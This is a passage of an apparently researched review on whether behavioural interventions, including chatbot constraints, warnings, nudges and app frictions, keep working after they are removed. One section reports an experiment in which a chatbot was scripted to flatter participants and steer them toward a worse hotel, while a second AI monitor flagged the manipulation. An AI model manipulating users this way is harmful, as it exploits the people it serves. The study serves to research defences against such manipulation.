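*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of contributing from the effect of waiting. The 398 participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Some had no AI, and some had an ordinary chatbot throughout. Others started with a guided mode that coached them without writing the text. One of these groups gained access to the ordinary mode once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. This requirement resembles cognitive forcing, in which people must reason about a problem before they see an AI system's advice.

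The last group only had to wait. The researchers matched each member to someone who had to contribute first, and made the ordinary mode available after as many minutes as that person had taken to unlock it. Eight people never got it because their match never unlocked it. If waiting were all that mattered, the two groups should have behaved alike.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Contribute first | Wait only |
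|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Prompts sent | None | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | None | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes judging passages afterwards | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

After the essay, everyone judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of which contained an error. People who had contributed first were faster, but overall accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 66.4% across the groups, with no significant differences. They may have been faster because they had spent longer with the sources while writing than people with the ordinary chatbot had. That wouldn't explain why they were also faster than the people who only waited, who had written for almost as long. However, that comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the waiting group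 later instead of assigning people to it at random. A timer fault also kept 14 people in the waiting group from getting the ordinary mode when they should have.

The judging task measured unaided skill. The experiment also gives a little evidence about later chatbot use, because the restriction ended while people were still writing. Of the 98 people who unlocked the ordinary mode by contributing, only 46 used it. The others may have shown restraint, but they could also have stayed in the guided mode because it remained on until the user switched, and some may have been nearly finished.

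The waiting group's results suggest that a habit of contributing first is an unlikely explanation. Of the 60 people in that group who got the ordinary mode, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing. Even so, only 33 of the 60 used the ordinary mode, and the small difference between that share and the other group's could be due to chance. Requiring people to choose a mode at the start of a second essay, with neither preselected, would show whether they had come to prefer guidance or had just left the setting alone.

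## What other behavioural interventions leave behind when they stop

The chatbot experiments tracked participants' later chatbot use for at most three weeks. Studies of electricity use, phone use and exercise have tracked people for weeks or years after an intervention ended, often with thousands of participants. Their results give a better idea of how quickly a changed behaviour fades and what helps it last.

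### How a habit forms

A habit needs a stable cue and repetition, and a reward helps. If someone eats an apple after lunch every day and enjoys it, finishing lunch eventually makes them reach for an apple without deciding to. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, describe four stages of this process: deciding to act, acting on the decision, repeating the action, and developing automaticity, which means doing it with little effort or deliberate intention. Any lasting change in behaviour involves the first three stages, but only habits reach the fourth.

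In a 2010 study, Phillippa Lally and three colleagues measured how long a habit takes to form. Volunteers chose something healthy to eat, drink or do once a day in a fixed situation, such as after breakfast. For 12 weeks they reported whether they had done it and how automatic it felt. Automaticity tended to rise quickly at first and then level off, so the researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores and calculated when it would reach 95% of its plateau. The median was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. Estimates above 84 days are projections beyond the end of the study.

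The Behavioral Scientist's *How Long Does It Take to Form a Habit?* reports that the 66-day figure describes only the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well. More than half of the volunteers did not show the expected pattern, and the article notes that those with a poor fit had typically performed the behaviour less often. The scores also relied on people's ability to judge how automatic their own behaviour was, a weakness Lally's team acknowledged, according to The Psychologist.

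Other studies found similar or longer times. In one that Singh and colleagues reviewed, healthy eating habits took a median of 59 days to form, but only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. In another, daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening. Habits that people chose for themselves tended to be stronger. The evidence is weak overall, since 11 of the 20 studies reviewed had a high risk of bias.

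A curve of the kind Lally's team used gives a rough idea of what a short intervention can achieve. For someone who starts with no automaticity and practises once a day, it is:

automaticity after t days = plateau × (1 − e^(−kt))

If the curve reaches 95% of the plateau on day 66, k is about 0.045. The same person would be at about 9% of the plateau after two days and 61% after three weeks. Even if the EPFL students used their form several times in each lab session, they had very little practice for forming a habit.

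### When the interface supplies the cue

More practice with the form might not have helped, because people learn to respond to whatever cue is present when they act. A student who fills in a field labelled "What have you tried so far?" a hundred times may develop a habit of answering that question when the field appears. An ordinary chatbot has no such field, so nothing triggers the habit. It also answers vague requests, so the reward for filling in the field is gone too.

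For the habit to outlast the form, the student has to associate it with something that remains once the form is gone, such as an error message in their own code. A designer could ask students to use the ordinary text box to explain what they have tried whenever they see an error. The error message would then be the cue from the start, and any extra reminder could appear less and less often. None of the chatbot experiments compared cues that remain after the constraint is removed with cues that disappear along with it.

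### Changed habits or changed light bulbs

The longest withdrawal experiments tested home energy reports, which the company Opower mails to American households on behalf of their electricity suppliers. Each report compares the household's electricity use with that of similar neighbours and gives tips for saving energy. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) studied 234,000 households at three sites. Households were randomly assigned to receive no reports, to receive them throughout, or to stop receiving them after about two years. At one site, whole blocks of neighbours were assigned together.

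At first, people responded much as they would to a passing reminder. They cut their electricity use within days of each of the first four reports, then began to slip back. In households that received quarterly reports, each cut was about 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. At the rate people were slipping back, that saving would have disappeared in a little over three months, but the next report arrived before then.

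After two years of reports, the savings were much more durable. The table shows how much less electricity households used each day than those that had never received reports:

| Site | Second year of reports | After reports stopped | Over the same period if reports continued | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 kWh | 0.59 kWh | 0.93 kWh | 0.69 |
| Northwest | 0.64 kWh | 0.58 kWh | 0.87 kWh | 0.92 |
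| Southwest | 0.84 kWh | 0.63 kWh | 1.01 kWh | 0.75 |

The figures for the period after the reports stopped are averages over more than two years. During that time the savings shrank by 10 to 20% a year, at least four times more slowly than between the first few reports. The repeated reports therefore had an effect that outlasted them, but continuing them still helped. Households that kept receiving reports saved 50 to 60% more than those that no longer did.

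The lasting savings may not have come from habit. A household can save electricity by remembering to turn off the lights, or by buying efficient bulbs, which save electricity without anyone having to remember. Allcott and Rogers checked records of the suppliers' own schemes for subsidizing insulation and efficient appliances and found that the schemes explained only a small share of the savings, but those records would not include bulbs bought at a supermarket.

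Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separated the effects of habits from those of equipment by studying homes whose residents moved out. Opower stopped sending reports when the original resident left, but the researchers could still see the home's electricity bills. Departing residents took their habits with them but presumably left behind equipment such as weather stripping. If the home kept using less electricity than similar homes that had never received reports, the equipment was the likely reason.

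The researchers used data from 38 experiments and nearly 140,000 homes whose residents had moved. The reports reduced electricity use by 2.14% before the move. After new residents moved in and received no reports, use was still 1.11% lower, so 52% of the reduction stayed with the home. The researchers attribute that share to equipment and the rest to habits. An earlier version, *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (2017), put the share that stayed at 35 to 55%.

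The 52% is a rough estimate. The two reductions have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.29 percentage points, so if their errors are independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. The method also assumes that the reports did not affect who moved out or in, and that people left the equipment behind. If some took their bulbs with them, equipment accounts for more than estimated and habits for less.

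The part attributed to habits is also not evidence that the habits last. Brandon and colleagues measured it while the original residents were still receiving reports, and did not follow them to their new homes. So it includes any effort that people would have dropped once the reports stopped.

Combining the two studies gives a very rough idea of how much of the savings from habits lasts. If equipment accounts for 52% of the savings and keeps working, habits account for the other 48%. At the three sites, 69 to 92% of all savings remained after the reports stopped, which would mean that about a third to four fifths of the savings from habits remained. However, the studies covered different groups of households, and the uncertainty about the 52% alone would allow a much wider range.

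The effects of energy reports may have lasted longer than those of similar interventions because households can install equipment that saves electricity. Brandon and colleagues note that comparing people with others also increases charitable giving, saving, tax compliance and voting, but these effects do not persist after the comparisons stop. Effects on water use do persist, and households can install devices that save water too, whereas few devices increase charitable giving.

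Chatbot users can make a one-time change that lasts, like installing an efficient bulb. Someone who saves a good prompt as a template, or sets the chatbot to ask what they have already tried, can keep a careful routine without having to remember it. Researchers who measured only the resulting conversations might mistake this for a habit.

### After the payments end

When people were paid to use their phones less, most of the reduction disappeared within weeks of the payments ending. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use.

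| Period | Reduction compared with the unpaid group | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes a day | |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes a day | 0.34 |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day | 0.21 |

If the reduction kept shrinking at the pace shown in the last two rows, it would be about two minutes a day after another 12 weeks.

Allcott and colleagues take the remaining reduction as evidence of habit formation, but they use the term slightly differently from Lally's team. In Allcott's model, using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, so using it less weakens the desire. The payments interrupted an old habit and did not have to build a new one. A chatbot constraint could work the same way if it stopped people from pasting in every problem they meet. Some participants may also have deleted an app or turned off notifications while they were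 being paid, which would be closer to a one-time change, like replacing a light bulb, than to a habit.

The experiment also gave a randomly chosen group the option to set a daily time limit for each app. Once they reached a limit, the app usually stayed blocked until the next day. They could change a limit, but only from the following day. In this group, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them in place through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on the apps than people without the feature.

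The experiment shows that many people will keep a restriction they have set for themselves. By contrast, the students who switched off an AI system's guardrails as soon as they could were removing restrictions someone else had chosen. The limits in the experiment stayed available until the end, so it does not show what would have happened without them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief by the researchers, cautions that their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own goals. Offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect.

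A much larger trial, published by Katy Milkman and colleagues in 2021, tested payments and reminders for going to the gym. The researchers randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to one of 53 programmes or to a control group for 28 days (Kish, 2021, *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise*). In the simplest programme, people planned their workouts, received a text message half an hour before each one, and earned about 22 cents per visit, according to Penn Today, a university news service. Other programmes added to these basic features.

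While they were running, 24 of the 53 programmes increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27%. The researchers continued to count visits for ten weeks afterwards, according to the newspaper Ventura Breeze. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks, which is about four of the 53. The news site Inverse lists the four:

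- a bonus for coming back after a missed workout
- messages saying that exercise is common and becoming more so
- free audiobooks that people could listen to only at the gym
- encouragement to plan the workout itself as well as the visit

One or more of these may be a false alarm. If none of the 53 programmes had a lasting effect, about one would still show a statistically significant increase by chance. The other 49, like the EPFL form, may have had a small lasting effect that did not reach significance. Each group had about 1,100 people on average, so a gain that had shrunk to a small fraction of its original size would be hard to detect.

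Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, told Kish that 28 days may have been too short to establish a habit. Someone who goes to the gym twice a week would repeat the behaviour only eight times in that period. The text messages and payments also ended together, so people lost both a cue and a reward.

### Three weeks of required use

Repeating an activity daily for three weeks does not guarantee that people will continue it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The researchers sent reminders, checked screenshots, and paid participants $110 for completing the study, with weekly bonuses of up to $10 for regular use.

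Both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers asked whether they had continued:

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up survey | 65 | 65 |
| Continued after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Were still going four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Missing answers can't explain the gap. Of those who finished the study, 13 people in the Replika group and 12 in the games group did not answer. If all 13 had continued with Replika and none of the 12 with the games, the figures would still be 35% for Replika and 52% for the games.

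Since the two groups had practised equally often, the number of repetitions can't explain the difference either. Once the payments stopped, whether people continued seems to have depended on what the activity itself offered them. The experiment can't show what that was, because the two apps shared many features, including something new each day and rewards for coming back.

Participants did the required task on about 94% of days, yet most of the Replika group stopped afterwards. Near-perfect use of a required step in a chatbot similarly gives designers only weak evidence that people would take that step unasked.

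Participants were assigned a chatbot, and habits that people choose tend to be stronger, so the result does not show that companion chatbots are less habit-forming than word games for people who seek out chatbots. Some participants may have played the word games before the study, and it is unclear how many would have been playing anyway because there was no group without an assigned task. People can also continue an activity without doing it automatically, and the follow-up survey did not measure automatic behaviour.

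The trial bears less directly on interface constraints than its subject suggests. Guingrich and Graziano required people to use a chatbot, but not to use it carefully, and then lifted that requirement. When a prompting form is removed, a student usually still wants help from the chatbot and so keeps having occasions to prompt carefully. That could make a careful routine easier to keep up than a daily chat with Replika, but it also gives the student frequent chances to find out that a careless prompt works well enough.

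### Whether only boosts last

One theory predicts which interventions should last. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges from boosts. A nudge changes the situation in which people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing financial incentives. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a typical nudge, and it works even if they learn nothing about pensions. A boost improves people's ability to make their own decisions, for instance by teaching them to understand medical statistics. It works only if they cooperate, and they can refuse.

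Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect behaviour to go back to what it was when a nudge ends, and the effects of a successful boost to persist. They apply the first half to nudges that don't educate, and the second to long-term boosts, which add a skill that people can use in many situations. A short-term boost improves performance only in a particular context. The prediction matches only part of the evidence:

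| Intervention | Type | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Social comparisons to increase giving, saving or voting | Nudge | Effects did not persist |
| Home energy reports | Nudge, with some practical advice | 69 to 92% of the savings remained |
| Messages that exercise is becoming more common | Nudge | Gym visits were still higher |
| Payments for using a phone less | Neither, because they change the incentives | 34% of the reduction remained, then 21% |
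| Bonus for returning to the gym | Neither | Gym visits were still higher |
| Listing obstacles to exercise and ways round them | Close to a boost | No measurable effect |

The energy reports are the clearest exception, because their effects lasted for years. Their tips may have taught people something, which would make the reports partly a boost. But equipment such as new bulbs and weather stripping, which saves electricity without requiring any skill, seems to account for about half of the effect. A nudge can therefore have a lasting effect if it gets people to make a one-time change that keeps working.

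The gym trial does not favour boosts either. Of the four programmes with lasting effects, only the planning one resembles a boost, and it was also a prompt. Inverse reports that asking people to list obstacles and ways to overcome them was not very useful, although in principle it gives people a method they can use again. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a single exercise in a four-week programme may not have taught anyone much.

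People may keep the skill that a boost taught them and still not use it, like many of the first-graders in the memory game.

The prediction is also hard to test fairly because Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff treat what happens after removal as a way to tell nudges from boosts. If researchers label an intervention a boost because its effects lasted, or call one whose effects faded an unsuccessful boost, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers have to choose the label before they see whether the effects last.

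The EPFL form, for example, is difficult to label because it could be a different kind of intervention for different students in the same class. It could be a short-term boost, because it helped students specify a request while the fields were there, or a long-term boost, if they learned what a good request contains. For a student who already knew that and filled in the fields only because they were on the screen, it was closer to a nudge. To label the form for each student in advance, researchers would have to test how well the student could write a prompt when asked, before the form appeared.

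## Warnings, pauses and reminders, in chatbots and before them

The EPFL form was meant partly to teach students. Designers add many other constraints, such as a request for confirmation before an AI system deletes a file, only to stop people at a risky moment. Friction meant to prevent harm is called safety friction, which also includes warnings, break reminders and time limits. Designers rarely plan to remove it, so most studies follow people only while it is in place, though its effect can wear off even then.

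### How people stop noticing a warning

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal as it repeats. Repetition can also form a habit, in which a response grows stronger. Someone who gets the same warning every day can develop both, reading the text less each time while clicking "Continue" becomes automatic.

The usual explanation is that people form a mental model of a signal when they first meet it, and respond less to later signals that match the model. A break from the signal weakens the model, so the response partly recovers. Changing the signal's appearance also helps, because the signal no longer matches the model. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas had already fallen sharply the second time people saw a warning.

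Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the process for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In their first experiment, people looked at 260 warnings a day for five days while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell during each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

The second experiment measured what people did. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

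The analysis covers 102 students, who each saw about five warnings a day. About a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, while for the other 47 its colours, layout or animation kept changing. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the rate was 55% with the fixed warning and 76% with the changing one.

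Small losses added up to this decline. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973 if the warning was fixed and 0.988 if it changed. A rejection rate of 87% means odds of 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or 6.7. Students saw about 71 warnings in 15 days, so the predicted odds at the end are:

- fixed warning: 6.7 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.0, a rejection rate of about 50%
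- changing warning: 6.7 × 0.988⁷¹ ≈ 2.8, a rejection rate of about 74%

Both figures are close to what the students did, although the calculation leaves out recovery between days. The odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when the student had gone at least a day without a warning. The evidence for this recovery is thin because the effect is significant only on a one-sided test (two-sided p ≈ 0.057).

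Students may also have learned that the warnings were false alarms, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues point out that the changing warnings were false alarms too, yet students continued to heed them more often. Inattention therefore explains at least part of the decline. Both problems would affect a chatbot's warnings, because most answers that carry a warning will turn out to be harmless.

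Habituation also complicates the retained share, because the effect of a warning depends on when researchers measure it. Suppose a warning creates a gap of 30 percentage points on the first day and 10 by the third week, and 5 remain after the warning is removed. The retained share is 0.17 if researchers divide by the first gap and 0.5 if they divide by the second. A warning that people have tuned out can therefore seem to leave a lasting habit simply because its effect was already small when it was removed.

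### A second look at an offensive reply

Twitter had more encouraging results with a prompt that appeared only when a user tried to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. The prompt displayed the reply and let the user send, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment with 219,052 users, in which a randomly chosen half never got the prompt and the others got it at most twice a day.

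People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers examined 100 edited replies and judged 37 to be less offensive than the original and 3 to be more offensive. Most of the other 60 were unchanged in substance or had asterisks in place of some letters of a swear word. Still, users with the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and they did not send fewer replies overall.

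The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. The researchers counted offensive replies at the moment when users tried to send them, before any prompt for that reply appeared:

| Offensive replies written in six weeks | Users without the prompt | Users with the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 109,446 | 109,394 | None |
| At least two | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
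| At least three | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| At least four | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| At least five | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

The paper's discussion puts the last difference at 20%, but its own counts give 12.9%.

A small effect at each step is enough to produce the widening gap, even if the prompt didn't work better the more often people saw it. Of the users who had written one offensive reply, 37.9% of the control group and 36.3% of the prompted group wrote a second. Of those who had written four, 68.1% and 67.0% wrote a fifth. The prompted group was slightly less likely to continue each time, and these differences multiplied. Altogether, prompted users wrote about 11% fewer offensive replies after their first one.

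Meanwhile, people responded less to the prompt itself. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, and they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. This looks like habituation, though people who had become more careful might also have written fewer replies that they were willing to cancel.

The drop in later offensive replies could have several causes. Some users may have learned to stop and think. Others may have held back because they expected the prompt to appear again. Users who cancelled an angry reply may also have left the argument, and so had less to be angry about that day. Other people also responded offensively slightly less often to the prompted group's flagged replies (2.9% of responses) than to the control group's (3.1%).

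Katsaros and colleagues call the drop a sustained change in behaviour that goes beyond the immediate response to a prompt. The drop lasted six weeks, but the prompt was in use throughout. If Twitter had then switched the prompt off for a random half of the prompted users, the researchers could have learned whether they still wrote fewer offensive replies without it.

### A few seconds before an app opens

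The smartphone app one sec interrupts people when they try to open apps they want to use less, such as Instagram. It displays a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue or give up. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 people who used the app for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app, and the number of attempts fell by 37% from the first week.

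The drop in attempts matters more for a study of habits, because people make an attempt before the delay begins. But the six-week study had no untreated group, and people may install such an app when they are using their phones unusually often, so their use might have fallen anyway. A separate test of the app's components found that the option to cancel the attempt had the strongest effect, so the delay alone may be less effective.

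A randomized trial of a similar app, Wellspent, did include a control group. The app showed participants full-screen reminders when they reached time limits they had set themselves. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that app users spent less time than the control group on the social media apps they found most problematic. Such reminders can therefore reduce use while they are on, although the trial found no significant improvement in a questionnaire measure of problematic social media use.

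A longer study, *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024), analysed an average of 13.4 weeks of logs from 1,039 people who already used one sec. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The share of attempts that people abandoned also fell over time.

That second trend has two opposite explanations, which look the same in the logs. Some users said they now opened an app only when they had a reason to, so they had no need to give up. Another user said they had become so used to waiting that the delay no longer helped.

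The researchers also looked at what happened when people took a break from one sec. They defined a break as a gap of more than two days between recorded attempts, and found 970 such gaps among 280 users, lasting nine days on average. People made many attempts just after a break and fewer over the next two days, so the researchers concluded that use of the other apps appears to rise during breaks and to fall quickly when people return to one sec.

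If so, the delay did not leave much of a habit, but the evidence is weak. The app records only the attempts it interrupts, so nobody knows what people did during the gaps. Someone who switched off one sec and scrolled all week would have the same gap in the log as someone who didn't use their phone at all.

The burst of attempts after a break may also come partly from how a break is defined. A break starts and ends with an attempt to open an app, and people tend to make several attempts close together. Half of all attempts came within 12 minutes of the previous one. The first hour after a break would therefore look busy even if nothing had changed, and the hour before a break looks busy for the same reason.

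### Lasting under friction and outlasting it

These studies show effects that last while friction continues, which is different from an effect that outlives it:

| Study | Time with the friction | Change while it continued | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues | Three weeks | Students heeded fewer warnings, especially if the warnings never changed | Not tested |
| Katsaros and colleagues | Six weeks | Users wrote fewer offensive replies | Not tested |
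| Grüning and colleagues | Six weeks | Users made fewer attempts to open apps | Not tested |
| Haliburton and colleagues | 13.4 weeks on average | Users made fewer attempts, but gave up on a smaller share of them | Use possibly rose during breaks |

Someone who expects a delay may not bother to open an app. This effect can continue for months without leaving a habit, because the person has only learned that opening the app takes effort. Once they learn that the delay is gone, they no longer have that reason to hold back. A change in what people want, or in what they do without thinking, could last even after they know the delay is gone.

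Researchers could separate the two by removing the delay for everyone and telling only a random half. If the informed half started opening the app more often straight away, they had been opening it less because they expected a delay. The other half would find out about the change after an attempt or two, so the comparison would have to focus on the first attempts.

Friction is one way to reduce excessive use of digital devices. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review, covers 32 studies, of which ten had people monitor their own use and five used friction. Gentler interventions can lose their effect quickly. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a study of reminders and settings built into iPhones, people's old pattern of phone use began to return after a few days.

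### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Overreliance means accepting output from an AI system that one should have checked or rejected. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people stop and reason, much as the essay experiment made some people contribute first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

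In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs for an AI system that suggested how to make meals lower in carbohydrates. People had to choose an ingredient themselves before seeing the system's suggestion in one design, wait for the suggestion in another, and click to request it in the third. Some of the suggestions were wrong. People using any of the three designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply got each suggestion with an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

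Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result when they tested forcing questions with 214 people doing writing tasks. For each task, an AI system produced a plan, then a draft based on that plan. Before they could review the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions. A plan for summarizing product reviews, for instance, might assume that every review is genuine. Others had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group got both sets of questions and a fourth got none.

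The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both sets of questions worked no better. But participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the less effective version. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to what worked in the 2021 experiment.

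Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether forcing protects people during a longer conversation with a manipulative chatbot. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or praising one product over another. In one case, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

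For some participants, a second AI system, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, it barked and then displayed a question about what the chatbot had just written. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing, a form of cognitive forcing. Two other groups had no dog but read about manipulative tactics before the conversation, and one of these also had to write an example.

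| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Read about the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Read about them and wrote an example | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a significant difference, and the compulsory reply gave no detectable protection. Half of the unprotected participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning.

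The group that had to reply followed the chatbot's steering 8.7 percentage points less often than the unprotected group, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 18 points. The true effect could therefore be nothing, or as large as the one observed for the dismissible warning. The two warning groups also did not differ significantly from each other. These results do not show that making people reply cancelled the benefit of the warning.

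The compulsory reply was also a weak form of forcing, because the software did not check content or length and a participant could type a single letter. The software also interrupted people repeatedly, including about four times per participant when the script called for no manipulation. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, asked about a specific plan when participants had to judge the work that was based on it.

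Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one. The dismissible warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. This gives little reason to expect them to resist manipulation once the warning is removed, since someone who cannot tell when a chatbot is steering them has no cue for a habit of resisting. The experiment did not test this directly, because the warning was still in place when it ended.

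### Six frictions and a second password

Chen and Gero built six chatbot interfaces around three types of constraint and had 24 people try them. Each person also used an ordinary chatbot and wrote once without AI. In every condition, participants had to write 50 to 80 words on a topic such as nuclear power or genetic modification.

All six constraints made the work feel harder and gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own. Participants also took longer on average with each constraint than when writing alone. They needed 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and more than twice as long when every prompt had to contain at least 20 words.

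Later in the same session, after an interview and some arithmetic, people tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for text written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for text written alone. Five of the six constraints improved recall, and the largest gain was 0.40, for the chatbot that only asked questions. The interface that made people draft an answer before the model replied did not improve recall. The model could still give them finished prose afterwards, and Chen and Gero suggest that people may then have adopted it without working through it.

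Some people met a constraint without doing what it was meant to encourage. One participant reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A researcher who measured only prompt length would have classed both as careful users, although neither had practised a useful habit.

Each of the 24 participants used all eight interfaces within about an hour, in different orders so that the effects of earlier interfaces would balance out. Those effects would be the main result of a study of lasting habits. Someone who had just spent several minutes answering the chatbot's questions, for example, might have prompted the ordinary chatbot differently next. But with so few people and only a few minutes on each interface, comparing people's prompts according to which interface they had used before would reveal little. The experiment did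 not test anyone's behaviour after a delay.

In *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation*, Ma, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did remove their constraint. They told 128 people they would need a password to log in to a survey. A control group saw only a bar showing the strength of their password. The other groups also got tips, such as a suggestion to add a symbol, when their password broke a rule. One group got brief tips, another got longer ones, and a third had to click to read at least one explanation before continuing.

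After a survey of about five minutes, everyone created a second password with only the bar. The three groups that had seen tips followed 92 to 94% of the rules the tips had flagged the first time. Among people who had been made to click, 93% followed every flagged rule, compared with about 80% in the other two groups.

The researchers did not calculate how often the control group fixed its own mistakes in the second password, so there is no baseline for the near-perfect persistence these figures suggest. The tips also responded to passwords as people typed them, so someone who had typed "tiger" and was about to add a number could have received a tip about numbers and later been counted as following it. Many people might have met most of the rules without any tips.

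A quiz at the end allowed a fairer comparison, because the researchers worked out which tips the control group would have received. On questions about symbols, the group that had to click answered 91.7% correctly, compared with 47.8% for the control group. This was the only rule with a significant difference. People learned at least one fact from the tips and still knew it minutes later. Ma and colleagues name the short interval as a limitation and did not test anyone's passwords after a longer delay.

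### Break reminders and limits in chatbots

Chatbot companies now use some of the same kinds of friction. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminder appears in a small window, which the user can dismiss to continue chatting. It resembles the last step of one sec, except that it appears during a session instead of at the start.

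In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice mode. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but the parent then gets a notification.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters. It limited them to two hours a day at first, then to less, until the ban took effect in late November. That schedule resembles fading, but it reduced access to the chatbot rather than support for using it well. A study of those teenagers could show whether they spent less time on companion chatbots overall or moved to another service.

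Two state laws require reminders. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers users of any age. Operators must tell users at the beginning of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice at the beginning is required no more than once a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

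Someone in New York who talks to a companion every day would get the opening notice about 365 times a year. The security-warning study suggests that they will soon stop reading it if the wording never changes. California's reminder would be much rarer. If the three hours must be one unbroken conversation, a teenager who chats for two hours every evening would never see it. A rare reminder may keep people's attention, but it gives them almost no practice in stopping.

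There appear to be no published figures on how these reminders or controls affect use. OpenAI's announcement included none. From July 2027, California's law will require operators to report to the state each year on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services, but not on whether users took breaks.

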